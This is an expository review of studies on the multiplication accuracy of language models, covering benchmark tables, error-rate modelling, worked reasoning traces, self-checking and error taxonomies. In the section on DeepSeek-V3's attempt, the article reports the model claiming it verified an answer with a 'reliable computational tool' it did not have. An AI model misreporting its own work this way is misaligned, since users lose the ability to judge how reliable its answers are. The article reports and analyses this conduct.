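In June 2026 Anand updated his test to cover 67 models, with five attempts at each of the seven products. In *LLM Mental Math* he reports perfect scores of 35 out of 35 for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3. Qwen 3.7 Plus scored 34 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 32. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 30, which would result from failing all five attempts at one product and getting the rest right. If that product was the nine-digit one, with a load of 324, the result is hard to reconcile with Balter and colleagues' finding of no errors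 up to a load of about 360.

The perfect scores are encouraging but don't establish that these models can multiply nine-digit numbers in general. A model that gets nine-digit products right only 55% of the time would still get five in a row about once in 20 tries. The test also has just one nine-digit problem, 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, which is a well-known curiosity, so a model may have seen the answer in its training text. The other long operands are also runs of consecutive digits, and the results have been online since 2025. These products may be easier than random ones, since GPT-4o got 123,456 × 789,012 right in the May 2025 run but only 2 out of 30 on Zhang and Graf's 5×5 problems. It attempted the first problem only once, though, so it could have been lucky. Anand calls the test an informal check, and his summary doesn't give the reasoning settings.

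*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* describes a larger experiment with eight open reasoning models, four of them small models trained on R1's outputs. The researchers gave each model 50 problems at every length from one to ten digits, with 32 attempts per problem, and tested both base 10 and base 7. In base 7, the digits run from 0 to 6 and each place is worth seven times the one to its right, so 5 × 4 = 2 × 7 + 6 is written as 26. The column method is the same as in base 10, but the multiplication table is unfamiliar.

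Every model solved every base-10 addition problem at least once in 32 attempts. In base-7 multiplication, the models failed all 32 attempts on an average of 40% of problems. The procedure for multiplying is the same in every base, so these models either can't apply it with an unfamiliar multiplication table or make far more mistakes when they do.

### The results side by side

"On" means that the model wrote a reasoning trace, and "off" that it didn't.

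| Test | Model and reasoning setting | Problems | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Waterloo, October 2024 | GPT-4o (off), o1 (on) | Number not given | GPT-4o struggled at 4 digits, o1 beyond 9 |
| Marjanović and colleagues, 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 (on) | 40 pairs per length, 6 attempts each | Always right to 6×6, mixed from 7×7 to 11×11, almost always wrong above 12×12 |
| *are llms any good at mental math*, May 2025 | o3 and o4-mini (on) | 7 fixed products, 1 attempt each | Right through 7×7; faulty answer key for 9×9 |
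| *are llms any good at mental math*, May 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 (on) | Same 7 products | Right through 3×3, wrong from 4×4 |
| Dalton, June 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (several thinking budgets) | Number not given | Abrupt fall, at longer lengths with a larger budget |
| Zhang and Graf, 2025 | o1 and DeepSeek-R1 (on), DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o (off) | Ten 5×5 problems, 3 runs | o1 30/30, R1 4/30, V3 28/30, GPT-4o 2/30 |
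| Kreitner and colleagues, 2025 | Eight leading models (extensive reasoning, or little to none) | Up to 15 significant digits | Very poor with little or no reasoning, much better with long traces |
| Balter and colleagues, 2026 | GPT-5.4 (not stated, probably off) | Generated problems, C up to 100 | 50% at C ≈ 69, about 4×4 |
| Balter and colleagues, 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (not stated, probably on) | Generated problems, C up to 400 | No errors to C = 100, decline from C ≈ 360 |
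| *Beyond Accuracy*, 2026 | Leading models as a group (settings not separated) | Six lengths, 1 to 15 digits | Above 50% through 8 digits, failure at 15 |
| *LLM Mental Math*, June 2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3 (not stated) | 7 fixed products, 5 attempts each | 35/35 for each model |
| *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, October 2026 | Eight open models (on) | 50 problems per length, 32 attempts each | On average 40% of base-7 problems unsolved, lengths 1 to 10 |
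| Bolton and colleagues, October 2026 | Gemma 4 E2B (off) | 8,100 problems at 2×2, 3,000 at 3×3 | 40% at 2×2, 2.6% at 3×3 |

The newest commercial models in the table are those from Anand's June 2026 run, and his is the weakest design.

### Does accuracy fall as constant slips predict?

If a model follows the column method and makes errors at a constant rate per step, its accuracy should fall from p to p^(k²) when the numbers become k times longer. None of these researchers made that comparison, so the predictions below apply the rule to their published figures.

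R1 is the clearest case of a reasoning model whose accuracy doesn't fit a constant chance of error per digit multiplication. Marjanović and colleagues found it always right at 6×6. Even if its true accuracy there was only 95%, a constant error rate would predict about 57% at 20×20, and about 81% at 12×12 and 79% at 13×13, where R1 almost always failed. Conversely, 5% accuracy at 13×13 would imply only about 53% at 6×6, which 240 traces without a failure rule out.

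So R1's slip rate can't have been constant, but there are several possible explanations. The researchers scored each trace only as right or wrong, so a trace that reached the 32,000-token limit without an answer would have counted as wrong. A 13×13 multiplication needs only about 3,400 tokens at ten tokens per operation, but R1 rechecks its work so often that it might have reached the limit on some problems. R1 may also have stopped using the full method when the numbers became long. Raju and Netrapalli's attention-noise formula predicts a steep fall in accuracy even for a model that follows the column method throughout. The bands show that errors become more frequent per step as the numbers grow, but not whether R1 lacked a general procedure.

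GPT-5.4's fitted curve is even steeper. It gives an accuracy of 95% at C = 50, where the exponent b₀ + b₁C is about 3.0, and 0.6% at C = 100 (a 5×5 problem without zeros), where the exponent is about −5.1. For numbers without zeros, doubling C doubles the number of operations, so a constant error rate per operation would predict an accuracy of 0.95², or roughly 90%, at C = 100.

The S-shaped curve that Balter and colleagues chose affects the exact figure at C = 100, but it can't produce the whole drop. They used it for convenience and acknowledge that a different function would match independent errors better. A model that slipped at a constant rate and reached 50% at the same load as GPT-5.4 would score about 60% at C = 50 and 36% at C = 100. An S-shaped curve fitted to those scores would slope much more gently than GPT-5.4's. The researchers also report that accuracy is often close to zero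 beyond C = 100.

The load measure itself is a bigger problem. 2×4 and 3×3 problems without zeros both have a load of 36, yet in Bolton and colleagues' test Gemma 4 E2B got 11.6% of 2×4 problems right and only 2.6% of 3×3 problems. In another part of Balter and colleagues' study, the two Qwen models scored 49% and 58% on 144 text problems with an average load of 177, where the study's fitted curves predict almost no correct answers. The models may have benefited from shortcuts, because the researchers had chosen those problems to suit particular methods, such as 49 × 51 for rounding. But a few very long problems could also have pulled up the average load while most of the set was easy, and we can't tell without the accuracy at each load.

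More importantly, GPT-5.4 probably wasn't using hidden reasoning. The k² rule applies to a model that writes out a procedure one operation at a time. If GPT-5.4 wrote little or no working, we would have no reason to expect its accuracy to follow the rule, and we could learn little from the steep fall about how reasoning models multiply.

Gemini 3.1 Pro was probably reasoning, and its results are compatible with a constant chance of a slip in each operation. A problem at C = 360 takes about 3.6 times as many operations as one at C = 100. If the model's accuracy was 99% at C = 100, a constant slip rate would lower it to 96% at C = 360, which could well look like the start of a decline. But Balter and colleagues don't give its accuracies in the extended range, so a sudden drop just beyond C = 360 is equally possible.

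The bands in *Beyond Accuracy* are too wide to show whether the rule holds. Under the rule, a model that gets 50% of eight-digit products right should get about 9% right at 15 digits, which most people would call failure. A model that gets 90% right at eight digits should still get 69% at 15. The reported failure at 15 digits therefore contradicts the rule only for models that scored well above 50% at eight digits.

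A seemingly abrupt drop in performance can also fit the rule. In the base-7 experiment, the 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs failed to solve 6% of 3×3 multiplications and 74% of 4×4 multiplications within 32 attempts. If every attempt at a 3×3 problem had the same chance of success, that chance would be about 8.4%, since (1 − 0.084)³² ≈ 0.06. Going from 3×3 to 4×4 multiplies the number of operations by (4/3)², or 1.78, so the rule predicts a success rate of 0.084^1.78, or about 1.2%. About two-thirds of the 4×4 problems would then remain unsolved after 32 attempts. With only 50 problems per length, chance could easily explain the difference from the observed 74%.

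The assumption of equal chances is only approximate, though. The 14-billion-parameter version got 14% of 6×6 base-7 problems right on its first attempt. If all the problems were equally hard for it, it should have solved about 99% of them within 32 attempts, but it solved only 84%. Some problems of the same length were evidently much harder for it than others.

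## What do models write while they multiply, and does writing more help?

To see how a model multiplies, we have to read what it writes, because accuracy figures only measure how often it succeeds. Few complete examples are public, so we can use them to illustrate the methods but not to estimate how common each one is.

### One product, three attempts

Anand's test is a weak measure of accuracy, but he also published some of the models' working. At its high reasoning setting, OpenAI's o3-mini correctly multiplied 1,234,567 × 8,901,234, using what *LLM Mental Math* calls a recursive strategy. OpenAI hides o3-mini's raw reasoning, so this working comes from its visible answer.

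The model first split 8,901,234 into 8,900,000 + 1,234. For the larger part it needed 1,234,567 × 89. Since 89 is 90 − 1, it multiplied by 90 and took one copy away:

111,111,030 − 1,234,567 = 109,876,463.

With five zeros added, that is 10,987,646,300,000. It then split 1,234 into 1,000 + 200 + 30 + 4 and added the four partial products:

1,234,567,000 + 246,913,400 + 37,037,010 + 4,938,268 = 1,523,455,678.

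The two parts add up to 10,989,169,755,678, which is correct.

The model used distributive decomposition for the whole problem, rounding and compensation for the 89, and decomposition again for the 1,234. It never wrote out columns. It seems to have chosen its methods based on the digits, since rounding to 90 suits 89 much better than 84. But each rewritten expression exactly equaled the one it replaced, so this approach can give the right product for numbers of any length if the model keeps splitting them until the pieces are easy.

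The written working doesn't go down to single digits. Multiplying 1,234,567 by 9 digit by digit takes seven single-digit products, with carries, but o3-mini wrote only the result, 11,111,103. It also wrote only the results when multiplying by 2, 3 and 4. We can't tell from the text how it got those numbers.

At its ordinary setting, o3-mini rounded twice. It correctly wrote 8,901,234 as 9,000,000 − 98,766, but then wrote 98,766 as 100,000 − 234 instead of 100,000 − 1,234. Every later line follows correctly from that mistake, so the final answer, 10,987,935,188,678, is too small by exactly 1,000 × 1,234,567. The method looks sound apart from this one mistake, although the mistake came in a rounding step that column multiplication doesn't have.

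DeepSeek-V3, which isn't primarily a reasoning model, changed method several times on the same problem. Its main mistakes were these:

| What DeepSeek-V3 was doing | What it wrote | Correct value |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding 98,766 to 100,000 | Difference of 12,234 | 1,234 |
| Multiplying 1,234,567 by 12,234, no working shown | 15,095,721,278 | 15,103,692,678 |
| Multiplying the original numbers directly, no working shown | 10,989,343,694,778 | 10,989,169,755,678 |
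| Multiplying 1,234,567 by 8,000,000 | 9,877,653,600,000 | 9,876,536,000,000 |
| Splitting off the thousands digit of 8,901,234 | 100 | 1,000 |

V3 began with rounding, got an implausible result and then simply stated a 14-digit product. It tried to confirm this product by redoing the rounding calculation. The final subtraction should have given 10,989,486,529,078, but V3 wrote 1,098,934,369,078. The first ten digits it wrote match those of the product it had stated, so it was probably reproducing its earlier answer.

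V3 then split 8,901,234 by place value and added the partial products, this time without addition errors. The result, 10,989,176,245,378, was much closer to the correct product because its two remaining mistakes nearly cancelled. V3 still rejected it and went back to the product it had given without working. It wrote that it had confirmed this answer with a "reliable computational tool", though it had no such tool.

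### Which method do models prefer?

Balter and colleagues looked more systematically for preferred multiplication methods in two open models, Qwen3-VL-30B and Qwen3-VL-235B. Both were "Instruct" versions, so the results don't directly describe reasoning-trained models.

The researchers didn't collect the models' own solutions. They took a multiplication problem, placed a short prewritten opening after it and measured how probable the model found each token of that opening. One opening announces the column method, another splits a factor into place-value parts and another uses a nearby round number. A neutral opening just promises to solve the problem step by step. The measure is the average loss per token:

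loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T) ÷ T,

where p₁ is the probability the model gives to the first token of the opening, and T is the number of tokens. A lower loss means the model finds the opening more natural. If it gives every token a probability of one half, the loss is 0.69. If it gives every token a probability of one in a thousand, the loss is 6.9.

The table shows each opening's loss minus that of the neutral opening, averaged over 144 problems.

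| Opening | 30B, text | 235B, text | 30B, image | 235B, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | −0.51 | +1.47 | +0.92 | +1.46 |
| Rounding and compensation | −0.44 | +1.88 | +1.65 | +2.21 |
| Columns | −0.44 | +2.34 | +0.98 | +2.27 |

Decomposition had the lowest loss of the three methods for both models, on both text and image problems. But only the 30B model on text problems had a lower loss for any of the methods than for the neutral opening, and its loss for decomposition was only slightly lower than for the other two. The gap between decomposition and the other methods was larger for the 235B model, but its loss for all three was much higher than for the neutral opening.

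The raw losses are a reason for even more caution. The 30B model's average loss on the decomposition opening was 7.02, or a typical probability of about 0.0009 per token, so the model would almost never begin a solution with those words. The probe therefore ranks several unlikely sentences, and the ranking may have little to do with what the model does when it writes its own opening.

The probe provides little evidence that these models pick the method that suits the numbers. Balter and colleagues built their problem set so that each problem favoured one method, with roughly equal numbers of problems for each method. The lowest-loss method matched the intended one on 34.0% of text problems for the 30B model and 28.5% for the 235B model. A model that preferred the same method every time would match on about a third.

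The researchers tested whether the models were reacting only to wording. When they paraphrased the openings in a different style, these match rates changed by only a few percentage points, though the losses became noisier. In another test, they offered a correct intermediate step and a plausible wrong one. On text problems, both models assigned the correct step a higher probability every time. This shows that the models can distinguish a good step from a bad one, at least on these problems, but not which steps they would take on their own. Balter and colleagues acknowledge that the probe measures compatibility with a method, not the model's internal algorithm.

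### Training a model to use one method

Balter and colleagues then tried to make the models use a single method. For each method, they trained an adapter (a small set of extra weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed) on about 850 artificial worked examples. They tested three adapters on 144 problems, which gave 432 comparisons with each original model.

The adapters mostly made the answers worse. With the 30B model, 1 answer changed from wrong to right and 113 from right to wrong. With the 235B model, the counts were 4 and 117. The original 30B and 235B models had solved about 71 and 83 of the 144 text problems, so the adapters made roughly half of the correct answers wrong. The researchers concluded that the models have a "well-tuned internal router" that chooses between methods, and that this works better than using any single method.

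Balter and colleagues' own control experiment weakens this explanation. They trained another adapter on text formatted like a worked solution but without arithmetic specific to any method, and it also made answers worse far more often than better. If training on artificial solutions does harm even when it doesn't impose a method, we don't need an internal router to explain why the other adapters failed. They accept that specialising in one method doesn't explain all the damage, but they still describe the damage as a disruption of the model's "native routing".

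The worked examples may also have been too simple for the test. The decomposition examples split the larger number into tens and ones, which works well for 99 × 40, since it becomes 90 × 40 + 9 × 40. But splitting 4,738 into 4,730 + 8 leaves a multiplication by 4,730 that is nearly as hard as the original. A model that learned to copy this split too literally would do badly on longer numbers, even if decomposition in general were a good method for it.

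Balter and colleagues found a partial product missing in 12 answers from the 30B model and 8 from the 235B model, but no dropped carries or answers of the wrong magnitude. The omissions would fit a model that has learned to start writing out a method without always finishing it, but they account for at most about a tenth of the lost answers.

The researchers also compared the adapters' weight changes using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of changes point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Adapters for different methods had an average similarity of 0.11 in the 30B model and 0.04 in the 235B model. Adapters trained on the same method from different random starting points were almost as unrelated, with similarities of 0.26 and 0.15. This small difference is weak evidence that each method uses a separate part of the network.

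### Do longer traces help DeepSeek-R1?

Marjanović and colleagues provide the best evidence on trace length in multiplication. For each operand length, they sorted R1's traces into five groups by number of tokens and calculated each group's accuracy. Trace length mattered only for medium-sized problems, from 7×7 to 11×11, where accuracy rose as traces got longer, peaked and then fell considerably.

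The researchers call the peak a "sweet spot" and conclude that each problem has a best length. The rise is easy to explain, because a model that writes too little has to do more of the calculation without writing out the steps, or leave parts out. The fall is harder to interpret. Overlong reasoning might cause errors, but a model could also write more because it was already having trouble.

One possible reason is that the problems in a group aren't equally hard, since some pairs of numbers have more zeros or fewer difficult carries than others. Suppose R1 gets 90% right on the easier half, using 8,000 tokens per problem, and 40% right on the harder half, using 16,000. Accuracy would then fall from 90% to 40% as traces get longer, even if writing more never made R1 less accurate.

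Marjanović and colleagues found the same rise and fall within several individual problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, with 50 R1 traces per problem. Differences in difficulty between problems can't explain that, but the errors themselves might. A trace with an early mistake is likely to run into contradictions, and the model then writes more while it tries to resolve them. Traces that hit the token limit would also count as both very long and wrong.

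Researchers can separate cause from correlation by changing the trace length directly. Marjanović and colleagues did this on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, by cutting off R1's reasoning after a fixed number of tokens and making it answer. R1 normally used 1,388 tokens on average, and they could remove nearly half of its output with little loss of accuracy. In Dalton's multiplication tests, by contrast, a higher token cap let Claude 3.7 Sonnet handle longer numbers before its accuracy fell. This difference makes sense if long multiplication needs the extra tokens more than simple word problems do.

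In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) stopped models once they had written a few plausible answers, instead of letting them re-examine those answers. This saved 24.5% of the reasoning tokens across five sets of mathematics problems, and accuracy fell by up to 2.9%. If the re-examination had done more harm than good, cutting it should have raised accuracy. These weren't multiplication problems, but the result gives some reason to doubt that length itself causes the fall in R1's curve.

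### A right answer rejected

Still, longer reasoning does sometimes ruin a correct answer. Marjanović and colleagues show this with a trace in which R1 multiplies 420,107,355 by 931,062,128.

R1 reduced the problem to one addition:

391,020,000,000,000,000 + 126,047,934,751,440.

The larger number is 420 million × 931 million, and the smaller one is the rest of the product. R1 added them using powers of ten and got 391,146,047,934,751,440, which is correct. It also counted the digits and confirmed that there were 18.

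R1 then compared this with the same two numbers written out in full but did not settle how they lined up. Its output proposed padding the shorter number with zeros and adding digit by digit, which would have settled the question, but rejected this as too time-consuming. Its final answer was 391,020,126,047,934,751,440, which is the first six digits of the larger number followed by the smaller number. This result has 21 digits and is about 1,000 times too large, although R1 had already written that the product should have 18.

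The mistake came from R1's attempt to check its work, so in this case the extra writing clearly hurt. The researchers suggest that such rejections are one reason accuracy falls in very long traces. The other possible reason they give is that the model takes a wrong approach early and never recovers. They don't report how many of the failures on 7×7 to 11×11 problems were of each kind, and we can't work that out from one example.

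### Are the checks independent?

Checking helps most if the check doesn't repeat the original mistake. Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, make this precise. They trained very small networks, with 1 million to 16 million parameters, to multiply in steps and to mark each step as right or wrong. For 347 × 86, the steps could be

347 × 86 + 0 → 347 × 80 + 2,082 → 347 × 0 + 29,842.

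Every line has the same value, so the network can check each step separately. If it marks a step wrong, it discards the step and tries again.

Let r be the chance that a proposed step is right, f the share of right steps that the check rejects, and m the share of wrong steps that it misses. If the network can retry as often as necessary, the share of accepted steps that are right is

r(1 − f) ÷ [r(1 − f) + (1 − r)m].

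This is greater than r whenever f + m is less than 1, so even a poor checker helps as long as it does better than guessing.

For example, a model that gets 99% of its steps right will complete 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time. If it also checks each step, missing half the wrong ones and rejecting 5% of the right ones, its success rate rises to about 59%. But if the check tends to repeat the original mistake and misses 95% of wrong steps, f + m is exactly 1 and the extra text leaves the success rate at 37%.

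DeepSeek-V3's attempt above comes close to this. It multiplied 1,234,567 by 8,000 in the rounding method and by 8,000,000 in the place-value method. Both results began with 98,776,536 instead of 9,876,536. After giving its final answer, V3 started the place-value calculation again, with the same wrong product and the same 100 in place of 1,000. The two methods weren't independent checks because both relied on a multiplication by 8 that V3 got wrong each time.

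Reasoning-trained models also tend to repeat themselves. Marjanović and colleagues found that R1 often re-examines an assumption it has already confirmed several times, which they call rumination. They measured it partly by counting repeated five-word sequences, and found more repetition on harder mathematics problems. A repeated check can still catch a random slip, since the model may get the step right the second time, but it is less useful against a mistake the model makes consistently.

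Kang and colleagues measured how often re-examination changes an answer. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models, including a later version of R1, on five sets of mathematics problems. Another language model marked each possible final answer in the traces. More than 90% of the re-examinations left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. The text after the first answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

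The 2% figure understates how well the checks work, because it includes checks of answers that were already right. If a model's first answer is right 70% of the time, a gain of 3.5 points means that it fixes about 12% of its wrong answers, after allowing for any right answers it spoils. That is still far below the 90% of slips that a model would have to catch to multiply numbers about three times as long. However, Kang and colleagues counted only checks made after a complete answer. When multiplying, a model can also check each partial product before adding them up, which may be more effective. A wrong digit in a multiplication should also be easier to spot on a second look than the conceptual mistakes that models can make in competition problems.

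Some wrong answers come from solutions in which every written equation is true. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) examined a model's solutions to word problems and found no false equation in 67.1% of the failures. Most multiplication errors should produce a false equation, since there is no story to misread, but an omitted partial product may not. When multiplying 347 by 86, a model can correctly write 347 × 6 = 2,082 and never multiply by the 80. Checking the written equations wouldn't reveal that one is missing.

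When Yu and colleagues trained their small networks with reinforcement learning, the networks checked their steps more often and did better on problems like those in training. But their checks did not consistently become more accurate.

### Do the written steps produce the answer?

A written solution would be poor evidence of a model's method if the model found the answer some other way. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, tested for this by changing the steps. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on multiplication problems worked out digit by digit. The model was nearly perfect when it wrote out the steps, but without them it already had difficulty multiplying two three-digit numbers.

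The numbers in the working mattered much more than the words. When the researchers trained the model on solutions with the words removed, it did about as well and sometimes better. It also kept nearly all its accuracy when they replaced the digits of each step with a single token that stored the result in a different form. If the same holds for larger models, extra text helps with multiplication mainly when it stores a result the model uses later.

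Zhu and colleagues then changed one number in the working of 4×4 problems and let the model continue. In one problem, they changed a carry from 2 to 4 in the middle of 8,493 × 7. The model wrote 59,471, the result the false carry gives, instead of the correct 59,451. It had evidently used the written carry rather than recalculating the product.

The change didn't always affect the result, most often because the model used a shortcut for multiplying by 0 or 1. In a problem with 7,967 × 1,000, the researchers changed a carry from 0 to 9. The next digit in the working changed as expected, but the model still gave the right partial product, apparently by copying 7,967. This shortcut works for numbers of any length, so it isn't evidence against a general algorithm, but it means some digits in the working had no effect on the result.

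Faulty working can also produce a correct answer by luck. In an artificial word problem from *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), the model adds 7 to the wrong quantity, but its answer is still right because both quantities are 0. Similarly, if a model read the wrong digit of an operand while multiplying, the misreading would not change the product if the two digits were the same. Scoring only the final product would miss such mistakes.

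Zhu and colleagues trained a small model to follow one fixed layout, whereas a reasoning-trained model is not restricted to one. Wrong answers from larger models give some evidence of whether the text they write affects their answers too. R1's 21-digit answer consists of two numbers from its own trace, so the written numbers must have shaped it. The final answer from o3-mini is exactly what its mistaken 234 implies, although the model may have made the same mistake earlier in its hidden reasoning. DeepSeek-V3, by contrast, rejected the result of its place-value calculation and returned to a product for which it had shown no working.

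## Which errors persist, and are they random or systematic?

The few published solutions contain different kinds of mistakes. OpenAI's o3-mini lost a digit when it rounded 98,766, DeepSeek-V3 got the same multiplication by 8 wrong in two calculations, and R1 joined two numbers end to end instead of adding them.

A random slip can happen at any step, and the model would probably get that step right on another try. A systematic error recurs at one kind of step or with one kind of number. If a model follows an algorithm and only fails by slipping at a constant rate, its errors should be random. To test this, researchers have to collect many wrong answers and find the step that failed in each.

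### What each error does to 347 × 86

This table shows how one mistake at each step would change 347 × 86, which is 29,842.

| Step that fails | Example | Final answer | Passes casting out nines? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying an operand | 374 instead of 347 | 32,164 | Yes |
| A digit product | 7 × 6 = 48 | 29,848 | No |
| A shift | 2,776 not moved one place to the left | 4,858 | Yes |
| A carry | 1 dropped when adding 2,082 and 27,760 | 29,742 | No |
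| A partial product | 40 × 86 left out | 26,402 | No |
| The final sum | 602 added twice | 30,444 | No |
| Copying the result | Two digits swapped | 29,482 | Yes |

Casting out nines is an old way to check arithmetic. You add up the digits of a number and repeat with the result until one digit is left. Both 347 and 86 give 14 and then 5. Since 5 × 5 = 25 and 2 + 5 = 7, the product must come down to 7, and 29,842 does. The answer with the dropped carry comes down to 6 and the one without 40 × 86 comes down to 5, so both fail the check. But 4,858 comes down to 7 and passes, even though it is only about a sixth of the right answer.

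The check doesn't catch the missed shift because it compares only remainders after division by 9. Every power of ten leaves a remainder of 1, so a digit contributes the same amount in any column. The check therefore can't detect two swapped digits or a number written in the wrong column. It does catch a single dropped carry, which makes the sum too small by a power of ten and so always changes the remainder. It misses an omitted partial product only if that product is a multiple of 9. A rough estimate would catch the missed shift, because 350 × 86 is about 30,000.

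The size of an error also helps identify its cause. The missed shift makes the answer too small by 24,984 (9 × 2,776), the omission by 3,440 (40 × 86), and the dropped carry by 100. R1's 21-digit answer to 420,107,355 × 931,062,128 is too large by 999 times the larger of the two numbers it was adding, as if it had moved that number three places to the left. Casting out nines would have missed this error too, because 999 is a multiple of 9.

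Researchers could use these clues on commercial models that hide their reasoning, since the clues require only the final answers. If a model's wrong products were arbitrary numbers, about one in nine would pass the check. A much higher share would suggest that the model often puts digits in the wrong place.

### Losing track of the place

In *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) asked four open models to multiply a three-digit number by a number with two to six digits. The prompt included worked examples in a fixed format: multiply the first number by each digit of the second, starting from the right, append the zeros each result needs, and then add up the results one at a time. The researchers sorted the errors in the models' written work into nine types, which they illustrated with 326 × 3,589.

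| Error type | Example |
|---|---|
| Recalling the operand | Another number in place of 326 |
| Choosing the next digit | Multiplying by 5 when the next digit is 8 |
| Copying that digit | Announcing 8 but calculating with another digit |
| Multiplying by one digit | 326 × 5 = 1,580 instead of 1,630 |
| Shifting the result | 16,300 instead of 163,000 |
| Too few steps | Stopping before the last digit |
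| Too many steps | Continuing after the last digit |
| Copying a partial product | 2,984 instead of 2,934 |
| Adding | 29,014 + 163,000 = 182,014 instead of 192,014 |

Choosing the wrong digit and shifting the result wrongly accounted for nearly all the errors.

| Model | Accuracy on 3×6 problems | Share of errors from a wrong digit or shift |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.0% | 96.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 8.1% | 89.9% |
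| Llama 3 8B | 0.0% | 92.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.3% | 96.6% |

Li and colleagues don't give separate figures for the two types, but each must account for at least 30% of the errors, their threshold for calling a type "key". The Qwen3 result may come from 3×8 problems, which they used for that model in another test. That would explain why Qwen3 scored lower than the older Qwen2.5.

If errors were equally likely at every step, these two types would be much less common. In this format, a 3×6 problem has six multiplications, each with five steps to get right: the operand, the choice of digit, the copied digit, the product and the shift. It also has five additions, each with two steps: copying a number and adding it. Only 12 of these 40 steps, or 30%, involve choosing a digit or shifting a result. This count is rough, since adding two long numbers is more work than copying one digit, but 30% is far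 below 90%.

These models mostly erred by using the wrong next digit or adding the wrong number of zeros, and seldom got the arithmetic itself wrong. Li and colleagues found that these two errors became more common as the second operand grew longer, while the others stayed at roughly the same level. A constant error rate per step wouldn't produce that pattern, because longer operands also require more products and additions, so arithmetic errors would have increased too.

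Skipping a digit can do more damage than leaving out one partial product. Suppose a model is multiplying 86 by 347 and skips the 4. If it still treats the 3 as 300, it gets 26,402. If it lets the 3 take the place of the 4, it gets 602 + 2,580 = 3,182. (Omissions also turned up after Balter and colleagues' adapter training, though they explained few of the lost answers.)

We would expect both kinds of error if Raju and Netrapalli are right that attention gives some weight to irrelevant digits. To choose the next digit, the network has to pick out one from several that look alike, and a longer operand contains more wrong digits it could pick. Multiplying 326 by 5, by contrast, requires only the two numbers it has just written.

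### Would the model make the same mistake again?

Li and colleagues measured the models' uncertainty when they made these errors, but didn't have the models repeat the steps that failed. They measured uncertainty as entropy, which is zero when a model gives one token all the probability and rises as it spreads the probability over more tokens.

Entropy was higher for wrong tokens than for right ones in all four models. In multiplication, Phi-3's average was 0.43 for wrong tokens and 0.11 for right ones. An entropy of 0.43 corresponds roughly to a probability of 85% for one token and 15% for another. For Qwen3 the averages were only 0.059 and 0.000. An entropy of 0.059 corresponds to about 99% for one token and 1% for another, so Qwen3 would probably repeat a typical mistake if it tried the step again. An average could, however, combine a few errors made with high uncertainty and others made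 with almost none.

Li and colleagues could correct many errors by switching off a single attention head, one of many small components in the model. In one experiment, they specified where each error would occur, and a small trained model chose which head to switch off there. This raised Qwen3's multiplication accuracy from 24.7% to 47.1%. Choosing a head at random worked less well, at least for Qwen2.5, so the gain didn't come just from disturbing the network at the right moment. For each model, eight to ten heads were enough to cover the main errors in five tasks. This suggests a recurring fault rather than random errors, although more than half of Qwen3's answers were still wrong.

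None of the four models used long reasoning in these tests. Qwen3 can, but the researchers ran it in its ordinary step-by-step mode. They tested one reasoning-trained model, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's outputs, but not on multiplication. It got 38.9% right when adding and subtracting a list of 50 numbers below 100. Li and colleagues don't break down its errors. For the other four models, 76% to 91% of the errors on that task came from mixing up plus and minus, so there too they mostly lost track of what to do rather than adding wrongly.

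### Adding up the partial products

*Making LLMs Say What They Think* (Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) found far more trouble in the last stage, where the model writes the total. Its models solved two-digit multiplications by writing two partial products and then the total, but the total didn't match the partial products in 18% of Qwen3-8B's solutions, 30% of Gemma 2 9B's and 80% of Llama 3.1 8B's. Yet in Li and colleagues' tests, which used much longer numbers, additions accounted for at most 3.4% of Qwen3's errors.

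Some of these mismatches may not be addition errors. Llama got 34.7% of the problems right, but its total matched the sum of the partial products in only 20.1% of its solutions, so in at least 14.6% the answer was right but didn't match the working. Notation may be one reason. When multiplying 47 by 86, many people write 282 and 376 and leave the last place of the second number blank, because it stands for 3,760. The total of 4,042 is right, but an automatic check would add 282 and 376 and report a mismatch.

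The model may also have recalled the product instead of using its own working. Hong and colleagues tested for this by changing a partial product slightly and checking whether the total changed with it. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from the network's internal state whether the total would change. The probe classified 23.6% of Qwen3's solutions as direct recall even though the total matched the working. Such recall is plausible only for short numbers.

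Longer multiplications have more partial products to add, which allows other kinds of error. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) gives examples from language models' solutions to word problems. One model added eight small numbers in a single step and got 32 instead of 28. Another used the safer method of adding nine numbers one at a time, but included one 48 too many and got 640 instead of 592. The paper also describes sums that left out a number. Multiplying two 20-digit numbers produces 20 partial products, so a model has many chances to repeat or skip one, even if it adds any two numbers perfectly.

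### Errors in adding two long numbers

Reasoning models become unreliable even at adding two numbers when the numbers are long enough. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, tested this on models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. For each length from 1 to 100 digits, they generated 100 pairs of random numbers and asked each model for the sums, 10,000 in total, with the instruction "Write just the answer." A response that contained several numbers counted as correct if any of them was right.

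Every model without code execution became much less accurate as the numbers grew, and most already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits. Some models, though, did better at certain lengths than at slightly shorter ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution did far better because it usually calculated the sum with a short program. It still made some errors because it either didn't run a program or miscopied the program's answer.

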